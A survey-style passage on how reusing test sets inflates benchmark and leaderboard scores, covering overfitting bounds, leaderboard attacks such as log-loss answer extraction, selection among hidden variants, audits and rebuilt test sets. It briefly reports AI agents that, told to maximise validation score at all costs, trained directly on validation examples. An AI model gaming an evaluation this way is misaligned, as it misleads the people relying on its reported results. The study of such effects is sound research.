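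This method lowers the worst-case error for k questions on a holdout of n examples from the order of √(k/n) to about k^(1/4)/√n. Leaving out constants, a holdout of 10,000 examples could answer about 10,000 questions to within 10 points, up from about 100 questions. Under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method can keep giving accurate answers beyond roughly n² questions that depend on earlier answers. The method also suits a leaderboard less well than a single research team, because organisers usually don't have each entrant's training data and the noise would sometimes put close rivals in the wrong order. Feldman and colleagues observed in 2019 that ordinary scoring was still the norm in both benchmarks and competitions.

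### Why practice may be kinder than the worst case

Competition records and newly collected test sets mostly show much less overfitting than √(k/n) would allow. One reason may be that most tests offer more than two answers. A wrong answer to a yes/no question reveals the right one, but learning that a photograph does not show a beagle leaves hundreds of other possible labels. Feldman and colleagues prove that with m equally likely answers, the worst-case gain falls to roughly √(k/(mn)) if the number of submissions is not too large. Getting the same gain therefore takes at least m/2 times as many submissions as on a yes/no test.

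Feldman and colleagues also attacked the ImageNet test used since 2012, which has 50,000 images and 1,000 possible labels. They gave the attacker a good model with 75.1% accuracy and 5,200 scored submissions. Using the model's probabilities to guide the guesses gained 0.42 points. Attacking only the 10,000 images on which the model was least confident gained 1.44 points, and considering only the model's two most likely labels for each of them raised the gain to 3.0 points. With the same number of submissions and questions, the simple vote on a yes/no test would gain about 10 points without any model. They think a well-meaning researcher is unlikely to do anything so elaborate by accident.

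If the gain scales with √(k/n), their result suggests that the best attack would have earned Baidu about 0.4 points in 2015, from 200 submissions on 100,000 images. The estimate is rough because the contest counted an image as correct if any of five guesses was right, and because Baidu's team may not have intended such an attack.

A further reason is that competing models resemble one another. If two models get almost the same questions right, a lucky choice of test questions raises both scores together, so testing the second adds little risk. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Under the ordinary union bound, calculated exactly, 257,397 models of average accuracy can share the 50,000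 images with every score within 1 point of the truth. Allowing for similarity makes that number about four times larger. Both figures are for models fixed in advance. The paper also proves a result for models that depend on earlier scores, but it requires all the models an entrant might have submitted to be similar enough, which is difficult to check.

Blum and Hardt offer a behavioural explanation. If researchers look only for clear improvements over the previous best and ignore small changes, they behave as though the leaderboard were a Ladder. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested a similar idea on eight datasets with AI agents that build machine learning models. On fresh data, agents that had learned only whether each model beat the best so far did as well as, or slightly better than, agents that had seen exact validation scores. Neither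 kind of feedback produced noticeable overfitting, which suggests that agents working normally make little use of the fine detail in a score.

When Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, 38 of 102 record-setting models scored more than 10% better on validation data than on fresh data. Some agents trained directly on the validation examples. This experiment is closer to contamination than to repeated scoring, so it doesn't show how much agents with the same instructions could overfit if they saw only their scores.

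### Why detailed scores leak more

An accuracy score gives only the number of correct answers, but other scoring rules can reveal which ones were correct. Many contests use log-loss, where entrants submit probabilities and each question adds a penalty of −ln(p), with p being the probability given to the correct answer. Suppose an entrant submits a probability of 1/2 on every yes/no question except three, so the penalty on those questions is the same whatever the answers are. For the other three, the entrant submits "yes" probabilities of 2/3, 4/5 and 16/17. Compared with a "yes", a "no" adds ln 2 to the total penalty on the first question, 2 ln 2 on the second and 4 ln 2 on the third. The eight possible combinations of answers give eight different totals, so a single score reveals all three answers.

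*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) describes how Whitehill extracted test answers from the published scores in the first stage of a Kaggle contest on cancer screening. He reached a log-loss of 0.00000, a perfect score to five decimal places, and ranked fourth out of 848 without training a model. The number of answers he could extract at a time was limited by how finely a computer can represent probabilities, since each extra question needs a probability much closer to 1. Rounding the published scores would slow the attack. Whitehill recommends deciding the contest on data that never contributes to a published score, as Kaggle does in its final ranking.

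Rankings without scores also leak information about the test answers if they are precise enough. Zheng describes an entrant who submits random answers from one account, then uses a second account to submit the same answers with one changed. The higher-ranked submission has that question right. The entrant repeats this with the next question, always submitting from the account that is behind, and can reach a perfect score after about as many submissions as there are questions. A ban on multiple accounts stops this attack if organisers can enforce it.

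Leaderboards for language models usually show a separate score for each of several tasks. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies a Ladder-like leaderboard whose users may weight the tasks as they like. Each weighting has its own best model, which lets many more submissions set a record and receive feedback. With a fixed number of tasks, the number of test questions needed for reliable scores grows only with log k, where k is the number of submissions, as it does for the Ladder. If the number of tasks also grows in proportion to log k, the number of test questions needed is on the order of √k, the same as for answering k arbitrary queries about the hidden data.

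They then attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks from 2024 and 2025. The attacker takes two existing models and submits systems that send each prompt to one or the other by a random rule. It keeps the rules that scored well and builds a final system that follows their majority vote. Choosing between two models turns an open-ended test into something like a yes/no one. Averaged over the benchmarks, the final system ranked first on the test questions in 95% of trials when the leaderboard published task-by-task scores for every system that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, and in 49% when it published only new records in the overall score. None of the final systems ranked first on fresh questions.

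The attacker made between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than most leaderboards allow. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem. Their experiment still weakens Blum and Hardt's explanation as it applies to language-model leaderboards, since researchers who respond only to clear improvements are less protected if there are ten ways to improve.

### What a submission limit buys

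The table collects these results for a test of 10,000 questions. Three columns give an upper bound on the error, in percentage points, with 95% confidence. The "better or not" column assumes the feedback that Bertran and colleagues gave their agents, with a stop after seven improvements. The exact-scores column uses an argument from Mania and colleagues. A score on n questions can take only n + 1 values, so there are at most (n + 1)^(k−1) possible histories before the k-th and last submission, and the fixed-model formula can cover them all. The last column gives the gain from a majority vote of k random submissions when the leaderboard gives exact scores. The vote itself is one more submission.

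| Submissions | Models fixed in advance | "Better or not" feedback | Exact scores | Gain from the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 30 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 68 | 10 |

A limit of three submissions keeps the error small even if the entrant tries to cheat and sees exact scores. By 200 submissions the guarantee is of little use, although the vote gains much less than the guarantee allows. A daily or weekly limit does not cap the total, so an entrant allowed five submissions a day can reach 1,000 in 200 days. On a test of 1,000 questions, every figure in the table would be roughly three times as large, except those already too large to be informative.

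Limiting feedback protects a test about as well as limiting submissions, and it excludes fewer candidates. The imaginary company with 20 candidates could submit only three for official scoring. If the organisers scored all 20 and withheld the results until all were submitted, the margin on 10,000 questions would rise only from 1.5 to 1.8 points. OpenKBP could have done this because it kept scores secret, but its organisers still counted one entry per team. The obstacle to scoring every candidate is often the cost of running the models, as in the UNICORN challenge, which these theorems do not address.

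Real leaderboards violate several of these assumptions. The formulas treat test questions as independent random draws, but many tests group them, as AA-Briefcase does with its four scenarios. Models tend to get questions in the same scenario right or wrong together, so the effective n is smaller and the margins are wider. The theory also assumes that an entrant learns about the answers only through its own scores. A language model whose training data included the questions violates this assumption before its first submission, and Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that they could not completely rule this out for their agents. Teams also read each other's published scores and copy what works, so the relevant k may be the total across all teams, even if each team obeys its limit.

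Few entrants behave like the attackers in these proofs. Most submit models that resemble their rivals' and change them for reasons unrelated to small differences in leaderboard score. An entrant who prepares every model before seeing any scores and revises none afterward meets the conditions of the fixed-model formula exactly, however many models there are.

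## Mathematical results on choosing a few models for the official test

A submission limit makes an entrant with many candidate models choose which to submit. If the entrant chooses one model using the development set and publishes its official score whatever the result, that score is fair, because the official questions played no part in the choice. Choosing between models by comparing their official scores inflates the published score, even if the organisers keep the other scores private.

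### Choosing on the development set

Suppose a company has 20 candidates whose true accuracies average 80%, with a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of 1 point. It scores each one on 500 development questions, which gives a standard error of 1.8 points. Luck adds to the real differences between candidates, so the scores have a larger standard deviation of √(1² + 1.8²), or about 2.05 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the leading candidate will score about 83.8% on average, 3.8 points above the mean.

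Real differences account for 1 part in 4.2, or 24%, of the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the scores, so on average 24% of any candidate's lead is real and the rest is luck. The leader's true accuracy is about 80.9%, and the company should expect its official score to be about 2.9 points below its development score. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. Selection bias alone produces the drop here, though it might be mistaken for a sign of contamination or adaptive overfitting.

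This calculation treats the candidates' errors as independent. If the errors correlate at 0.5, as they might when all the candidates answer the same questions, the expected fall is about 1.9 points.

The same thing happens in business decisions. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a firm that picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect its true value to fall short of the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, distinguishes between comparing the winner's score with its own true value and comparing it with the true value of the best option. In the example, 83.8% overstates the chosen model's accuracy by 2.9 points, which is the figure that matters to a customer. It overstates what the company can build by only 2.0 points, because the best of the 20 candidates has a true accuracy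 of about 81.9%.

Comparing one paper's development score with another's official score misleads readers. Suppose a rival publishes an official score of 82% for a model whose true accuracy is 82%. The company's development score of 83.8% makes its model look 1.8 points better, when it is about 1.1 points worse. To correct for this, a reader would need to know how many candidates the company tried, how much they differed and how many questions the development set had.

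In the example, the development leader is truly the best of the 20 models only about one time in five, so submitting the leader alone would usually keep the best model off the official test. A model from the middle of the development ranking is truly better than the leader about one time in four. Submitting the top three raises the best model's chance of getting an official score to a little under half. With 5,000 development questions instead of 500, the leader's true accuracy would be about 1.6 points above average instead of 0.9, and the expected fall in its score would be only half a point. A strict submission limit therefore does the most harm to teams with little development data, like the UNICORN entrant who could not tell which version to enter.

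### Choosing on the official test

Now suppose the company can get private official scores for all its variants and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. If a company tests 27 equally good variants, the highest score tends to overstate how good that variant is. Auction economists call this the winner's curse, because the winning bidder for an oil field is often the one that most overestimated the oil. In the 1969 sale of drilling leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million, according to *Decision System Engineering* (2026).

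*Decision System Engineering* also gives a formula for the expected gain from choosing the best of N equally good options:

gain = m_N × √(V(1 − λ))

V is the variance of the error in one score, λ is the correlation between the errors of different variants, and m_N is the average of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 variants, m_N is 2.0. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error (√V) at 80% accuracy is 1.26 points. If the variants' errors are independent, the best official score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. If they correlate at 0.9, which is plausible for versions of one model that mostly make the same mistakes, it will be about 0.8 points too high.

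The first few tries contribute most of the gain. The highest of three draws averages 0.85, so with independent errors, a limit of three private scorings still allows a gain of about 1.1 points, compared with 2.5 for 27. The gain is smaller when the variants' true accuracies differ, because the winner's position then depends more on quality. If the 27 variants' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner's score is about 2.0 points too high. With a standard deviation of 3 points, it is about 1.0 too high. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their earlier figures, also confirmed that disappointment is smaller when the options' true values lie further apart.

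The remedy is to choose using separate questions, as with a development set. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to developers who try many prompts with one model. Its method freezes a shortlist of configurations and splits a fresh pool of questions in two, using one part to weight the configurations and the other to score them. It then repeats this with new splits and averages the results. In tests with eleven open-weight models, reporting the winning configuration's own score sometimes overstated performance and could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

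In the main experiments, however, the method's estimate is close to the average performance of the whole shortlist, because a configuration that scores 84% gets only 4% more weight than one that scores 80%. A developer who intends to use only the best configuration can expect somewhat better performance than this estimate.

### The luck of first place

A leaderboard makes a similar selection in public, so the model in first place probably owes some of its score to luck, even if every entrant submits only one model. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much by resampling a benchmark's tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, they repeatedly draw 268 tasks at random with replacement and rerank the models on each sample. They measure how much higher each sample's top model scores on that sample than on the full benchmark, average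 these differences, and scale the average down to suit 500 tasks.

In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with 173 entries, two systems shared first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score was 0.9 points too high. The benchmark could not reliably rank the 13 entries in the leading group. In 2025 the top score rose 13 times, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. This suggests that luck could account for many claimed records, though the comparison is a little loose because the 0.9-point estimate is for a later leaderboard.

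Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated bias in the first-place score ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on a LiveBench test with 50 tasks. To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, chose a winner on one half and scored it on the other. The average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points before their correction and 0.73 after it. Errors would be smaller on the full benchmarks, because halving the number of tasks increases this kind of bias by a factor of about 1.4.

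Like ordinary chance error, this bias shrinks only with more tasks, so withholding the questions does not reduce it. The correction covers only the models on the leaderboard, so it would not account for the further bias that a company's unpublished variants would add.

### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Outsiders cannot resample models that a company tested in private and dropped. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate how many hidden variants a published lead could survive, instead of guessing how many there were. They took the idea from the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who asked in 1979 how many unpublished failures it would take to overturn a published finding.

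In this mathematical model, a company privately scores k variants of an AI model and submits the best, and the leaderboard shows its lead over a fixed rival. Each score is an AI model's true accuracy plus normally distributed random error from three sources. The first is the difficulty of the questions, which affects every AI model and cancels out when scores are subtracted. The second is shared by the company's variants because they are related. The third is particular to each variant, which is why testing more variants gives a company more chances of a high score.

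The test asks whether the lead could have arisen if none of the k variants were truly better than the rival. Yang and Chen prove that a misleading lead is most likely when every variant is exactly as good as the rival, so they assume that. Let z be the lead divided by its standard error. The chance that the best of k variants shows a lead of z or more is then

p = average over H of [1 − Φ((z − √r·H)/√(1 − r))^k], where r = 1 − (1 − ρ_w)/(2(1 − ρ_b))

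Here ρ_w is the correlation between the scores of two variants, ρ_b is the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's, and r is the resulting correlation between the variants' leads. H is a random draw representing the luck those leads share, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below x. Once H is fixed, the remaining luck is independent, so Φ to the power k is the chance that all k leads stay below z, and 1 minus that is the chance that at least one reaches z.

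A lead survives k variants if p is at most 5%. For each correlation ρ_w between variants, Yang and Chen find the largest k that the lead survives, and these values form a sensitivity curve. If the curve's value is 17 at a correlation of 0.56, the lead survives up to 17 hidden variants, provided every pair of them correlates at 0.56 or more. At exactly that correlation, it would not survive 27. The curve does not show how many variants the company tried.

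The correlation used must be the lowest between any two variants, not the average, because one unusual variant among many near-copies still gives the company another chance at a lucky score. With a single model, a lead needs a z of 1.64 to be significant at the 5% level. With 27 variants and ρ_b at 0.5, it needs 2.68 if ρ_w is 0.56 and 2.31 if ρ_w is 0.86. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of variants and assumes nothing about correlation, requires 2.90.

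### Matching the correlation to the ranked score

Pooling all the questions and correlating two models' right and wrong answers is the easiest way to measure how alike the models are, but Yang and Chen show that it can give the wrong number. They trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU (14,042 general knowledge questions) and GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems). The pooled correlation was 0.90. But the Open LLM Leaderboard, which they wanted to audit, ranks models by a plain average of benchmark scores, and the correlation of that average was only 0.46.

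This happens because the two tests differ in size. A smaller test gives a noisier score, and a plain average counts GSM8K as much as MMLU, so GSM8K accounted for about 91% of the chance variation in the combined score. The variants were much less correlated on GSM8K (0.40) than on MMLU (0.94). Weighting these correlations by 91% and 9% gives about 0.45, close to the measured 0.46. When the questions are pooled instead, MMLU dominates because it has more than ten times as many.

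In the example of 27 equally good variants, the best score is about 0.8 points too high if the correlation is 0.90 and about 1.9 points too high if it is 0.46.

The lower correlation isn't always right either, because it assumes that a fresh test would have new questions on the same subjects. When Yang and Chen resampled MMLU's 57 subjects as whole blocks, as if a fresh test might cover a different mix of subjects, the correlation rose to 0.92. An auditor has to decide what a fresh test would look like before choosing a correlation.

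### The audit of the Open LLM Leaderboard

Yang and Chen applied the method to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models that has since closed. Using the results of 395 models on 28,659 questions, they compared each model with the next lower-ranked model from a different organisation, which gave 394 claims that one model was better than another. Only three of these claims had a z above 1.64, so the other 391 lacked statistical support before any correction for hidden variants. The median z was 0.17.

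This undermines any claim that rests on moving up one place, but it does not make the whole ranking meaningless. Neighbours in a list of 395 models are bound to be close, and the audit did not test whether the model in 10th place was better than the one in 200th.

Yang and Chen tested the three remaining claims by assuming 27 hidden variants with a correlation of at least 0.56. The claim for the third-placed model lost its support with as few as three variants. The second-placed model resembled its rival so closely that the formula did not apply, though its lead passed the Bonferroni correction. The first-placed model led by about 1.05 points (z = 2.61), and whether that lead holds up depends on the correlation. The table gives the number of hidden variants that this lead survives. The last column also allows for error in the estimates of ρ_b and of the lead's standard error.

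| Lowest correlation between hidden variants | Variants the lead survives | Allowing for error in the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

The first-placed model's lead survives a choice among 27 variants only if the correlation between variants is at least 0.69, or 0.85 with the stricter calculation. The only evidence on realistic correlations comes from public models. In 12 families of related models on the leaderboard, the least similar pair had a correlation of 0.57. Yang and Chen also trained three families of 20 variants each, and their least similar pairs had correlations between 0.42 and 0.45. A family trained on examples of preferred answers had higher correlations, at 0.72 or above. The lead would not survive 27 variants at the correlations found for ordinary retraining, but nobody outside a large AI company knows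 how alike its private variants are.

Some leads remain significant after correction. On the second version of the leaderboard, the fourth-placed model had a z of 3.01 and passed every correction for 27 variants. Among the top 30 claims on that version, five passed the uncorrected test, and two of those also passed after correction.

The method also assumes that the company fixed its variants before seeing any scores, so it does not cover adaptive overfitting, and it does not account for contamination. The figure of 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, a different kind of leaderboard, and Yang and Chen had no private development records for any of the models they audited, so every verdict is conditional. They suggest that organisers ask each entrant for the number of candidates and a record of how it fixed the set, and publish the sensitivity curve alongside the score. Organisers would still have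 to trust the number each entrant declared.

### Models without an official score

Corrections of this kind apply to published scores. Researchers also average official scores and fit trends to them, but the models with official scores are not a random sample of the models developers built, because developers picked the ones that looked good.

Suppose many companies have candidates like the 20 in the first example, and each submits a candidate to the official test only if it scores above 82% on the development set. About one candidate in six qualifies. The qualifiers' true accuracy averages about 80.7%, against 80% for all candidates. Although each official score is a fair measure of its own model, the average official score is therefore about 0.7 points higher than the average accuracy of all candidates.

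Trends can mislead in the same way. Suppose a company trains three candidates one year and 20 the next, with no change in their typical quality, and each year submits the one with the best development score. Its expected official score rises from 80.4% to 80.9%. Customers get a slightly better model, but a reader might attribute the gain to better training methods when the company had only trained more candidates.

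Many models have no public score on many benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, which filled only 7.6% of the table, with popular models and benchmarks over-represented. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected developers' own reports for 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks, which filled 10.3%. Many scores are missing because the benchmark is newer than the model's report. Others may be missing because a developer saw a poor score and left it out, and the tables do not show why a given score is missing.

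Statistical methods for filling in missing scores often assume that the scores are missing at random, as *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) notes of one standard method. Under this assumption, the chance that a score is missing can depend on things researchers can observe, such as developer size, but not on the score itself. If small developers send fewer models, researchers can give each small developer's score more weight. This does not help if small developers send only their best models, because those scores are too high.

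In *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, Howe (2026) simulated a setting where the chance of observing a result depended on unobserved random variation in that result. Where data were scarce, ranges that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only 64% of the time. Reweighting using the exact probability of observing each result lowered this to 43%.

Howe's alternative comes from the economist James Heckman, who in 1979 proposed modelling the selection and the outcome together. Heckman's method estimates the average excess of the observed results as ρσλ, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes and ρ is the correlation between the outcome and whatever decides the selection. The third term, λ, is the inverse Mills ratio, which grows as the selection becomes stricter. In the example with the 82% cut-off, σ is 1 point, ρ is 0.49 and λ is 1.5, which gives the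 excess of 0.7 points. A researcher who estimated all three could subtract the excess.

In the simulation, this correction brought the ranges back to 89% with an instrument, something that affects whether a score appears but not the score itself. Without one, it reached only 40%. Public benchmark tables seldom provide an instrument. Howe fitted the model to tables from Papers with Code, a site that collected results from machine learning papers, and 8 of 13 fits failed, estimating a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. Howe suggests conference page limits and dataset release dates as possible instruments.

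Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that a model's known scores predict its others with a typical error of 4.6 points, which is larger than most of the leads a leaderboard reader would want to check. They tested this by hiding published scores, so the test cannot show how well the method predicts scores that a developer chose to withhold.

Organisers could create an instrument themselves by filling some of the places by lottery when they have more applicants than they can test. The scores of the models chosen by lottery would be a fair sample of the applicants' scores, though they would provide no information about models whose developers never applied.

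## What new test sets and competition records show

After 200 submissions to a test of 10,000 questions, a score could in theory be wrong by 2 points or by 30, depending on how entrants behave. To see which is closer to what happens in practice, researchers have written new questions of the same kind and run existing models on them. They have also studied contests whose organisers withheld part of the test until the end. The best-known studies date from 2019 to 2024. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but researchers still use their methods.

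### Two rebuilt image tests

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. By 2019, researchers had spent about ten years tuning models on it and on ImageNet, with hardly any restrictions. The CIFAR-10 test labels were public, as were the labels for the 50,000 ImageNet development images on which most papers reported accuracy. If repeated use makes a test set less reliable, these two should have become unreliable by then.

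In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built second test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 2,000 and 10,000 images respectively. They collected new photographs from the original sources, limited the ImageNet ones to uploads from a similar period, and reused the original labelling instructions. They then tested more than 30 CIFAR-10 models and more than 65 ImageNet models on the new sets.

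Scores fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. The order of the models barely changed, and the changes near the top were between models less than half a point apart. To find the cause of the drop, Recht and colleagues split it into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − A) + (A − B) + (B − new score)

The drop in a model's accuracy from the old test set to the new one has three parts. Adaptive overfitting is the difference between the model's score on the old test set and its true accuracy on images like the old ones. The distribution gap is the difference between its true accuracy on images like the old ones and on images like the new ones, and it covers any difference in difficulty between the two collections. Chance error is the difference between its true accuracy on images like the new ones and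 its score on the new test set, which is at most about 1 point with 10,000 images.

If a single model scores lower on a new test set, the cause could be overfitting to the old test or a harder new one. Comparing ten years of models helps separate the two explanations. Later models lost less accuracy than early ones, whereas overfitting should have made them lose more, because they went through more tuning on the same images. On ImageNet, the new score was about 1.11 × the old score − 20.2, so a model that moved from 70% to 80% on the old test would move from 57.5% to 68.6% on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the slope was 1.69.

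A further experiment supports the view that the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues had asked at least ten crowd workers to pick out the images that showed a given class, and recorded the share of workers who picked each image. They built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool, each with a different average share. In the first set the average was 73%, close to the 71% for the original images, and accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. Accuracy was 3.2 points lower on the set with an average of 85%, and 2.1 points higher on the set with an average of 93%. All three sets had correct labels, so a minor choice in cleaning the data moved the average score by about 14 points.

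A simple formula shows why a harder test need not disturb the order. Recht and colleagues suppose that a classifier has a skill s, that each image has a difficulty, and that the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is again the standard normal curve. If the difficulties in a test average μ, with standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

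Raising μ lowers every classifier's accuracy without changing their ranking, and it widens the gaps between good classifiers. For example, if a new test subtracts 0.3 inside Φ, classifiers with accuracies of 80% and 70% fall to about 71% and 59%.

A harder test would therefore produce a slope above 1 on its own, so the slope is weaker evidence against overfitting than it seems. On the scale inside the Φ, the best ImageNet model lost 0.36 between the two tests, while AlexNet, from 2012, lost 0.31. If the best model had also lost 0.31, it would have scored about 73.7% instead of 72.2%. Adaptive overfitting of a point or so may explain that difference, but a wider spread of difficulties would have the same effect. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that their design would miss any overfitting that lowered every model's new score by the same amount.

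### A reading test with a secret official set

SQuAD differs from the image tests because Stanford keeps the official questions secret and runs entrants' code itself. This let Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) rerun more than 100 submitted models unchanged for *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They wrote four new test sets, one from Wikipedia and three from other kinds of text, using nearly the same procedure for each. Models were scored by F1, which measures the word overlap between a model's answer and a correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100. For comparison, members of the team also answered about 1,000 questions from each set.

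| Source of the new questions | Questions | Average drop for models | Drop for people | Gain on the new set per point gained on the old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit posts | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon reviews | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

Only the Wikipedia row tests for adaptive overfitting, because only those questions come from the original kind of text. Miller and colleagues find no evidence of it. The slope of 0.92 means that better models lost slightly more. XLNet, then the leader, lost 2.7 points, while an older system called AllenNLP BiDAF lost 0.7. The new answers are probably a little noisier, which lowers the highest scores most. Overfitting would also produce this pattern, but the human volunteers, who had never tuned anything on the old test, lost 2.7 points too.

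The other rows show how much a score depends on the kind of text. XLNet stayed first on the new Wikipedia questions but fell to fifth on the Amazon reviews. On newspaper articles it lost nearly 10 points, while BERT, a rival model, lost about 2. A ranking from one kind of text predicts rankings on new questions of that kind fairly well, but it is less reliable for other kinds.

Miller and colleagues also compared scores on the secret test with scores on SQuAD's development set, whose answers are public and which every team had used heavily. The scores matched closely for all but three models, whose developers had trained them on the development set. Without the secret test, this contamination would have been much harder to detect.

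### Public and private scores on Kaggle

When a model scores lower on a new test set, researchers can only partly separate the effect of harder examples from that of overfitting to the old set. Most Kaggle contests avoid this problem because Kaggle splits the test examples at random into public and private parts, without telling entrants which are which. Entrants can tune their models only to the public scores, so public scores that are consistently higher than private ones are a sign of adaptive overfitting.

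In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, the only metric for which they could calculate chance error. For each contest, they plotted every submission's private score against its public score, then did the same for the top 10% of submissions. They also calculated how often a random split would produce a gap between the two scores as large as the one they saw.

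In 33 of the 34 contests, public and private scores agreed closely across the submissions as a whole. The busiest contest, on predicting voting outcomes, had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public examples. On a yes/no test of that size, a majority vote over that many random submissions could gain about 12 points, while models fixed in advance would all score within about 0.5 points of their true scores. The contest's scores looked much more like those of models fixed in advance, even among the top 10%.

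The finer checks found that public and private scores differed by about 1 point among the top submissions in two of the four busiest contests. The public score was higher in a contest on predicting insurance purchases, as overfitting would cause, but the private score was higher in the other contest. Large gaps were also more common among the top submissions than among teams' first submissions, which had the least chance to adapt to the public scores. With test sets this large, though, even a gap of a small fraction of a point is statistically significant.

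Five contests had much larger average gaps, but overfitting is probably not the cause in any of them. The largest gap was in a contest on detecting the surface beneath a robot, whose organisers confirmed that the split was not simply random. Another contest used about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, so its effective sample size was closer to seven than to 4,000. The other three each had a very small public or private part, with 90, 100 and 209 examples. In all five, the gap was smaller among the very best submissions, whereas overfitting would make it larger. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

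They also question whether limits on reusing a test set make results more reliable. Their data cannot settle this because Kaggle normally caps each team's daily submissions, so the data only show what happens under a limit. Results on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet development set, which had no limit, held up nearly as well and are better evidence for their doubt. Neither kind of study covers deliberate attacks, which appear to be rare. Comparing public and private scores from a random split also cannot reveal contamination, because both scores rise together if the answers to the whole test have leaked.

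### Matched questions for language models

Contamination became the larger worry once developers trained models on text from the whole web. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for it by writing GSM1k, a private test set modelled on GSM8K, the public set of school mathematics problems. Human annotators wrote 2,108 problems without help from any language model. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. After a quality audit and a final selection to match the size of GSM8K's answers, 1,205 problems remained.

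A drop in scores could mean that the new problems are harder, so Zhang and colleagues checked in several ways that theirs matched GSM8K's. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15-minute sessions, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets. Recht and colleagues had also tested people, but only on CIFAR-10, where their average performance did not change significantly on the new images.

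The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on the public problems. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and of the French company Mistral's models also scored lower on GSM1k. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop. With about 1,200 problems in each set, two scores near 80% can differ by about 3 points by chance, so chance could explain the smaller drops for individual models. It is a less likely explanation when the drop recurs across a whole family of models.

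Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K's problems tended to lose more on the new set (the squared rank correlation was 0.36). This points to contamination, because tuning a model on its scores would not teach it the wording of the questions. The relationship is loose, however, and a model that had memorised problems could still solve new ones. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

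The leading models may have avoided a drop because their developers cleaned the training data better, or because the models had learned enough arithmetic that exposure to the answers made no difference. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and a company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for one model alone. If they are right, contamination distorts comparisons most among middling models, for which the test is still hard, and a model with a near-perfect score can still have been trained on contaminated data.

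The team kept GSM1k secret and promised to publish it by June 2025, or sooner if three open models of different origins reached 95% accuracy. It had to send the questions to companies' servers to test their models, so the set was only semi-private. The team also held back a few extra problems that it never sent to anyone.

### Altered tasks and current models

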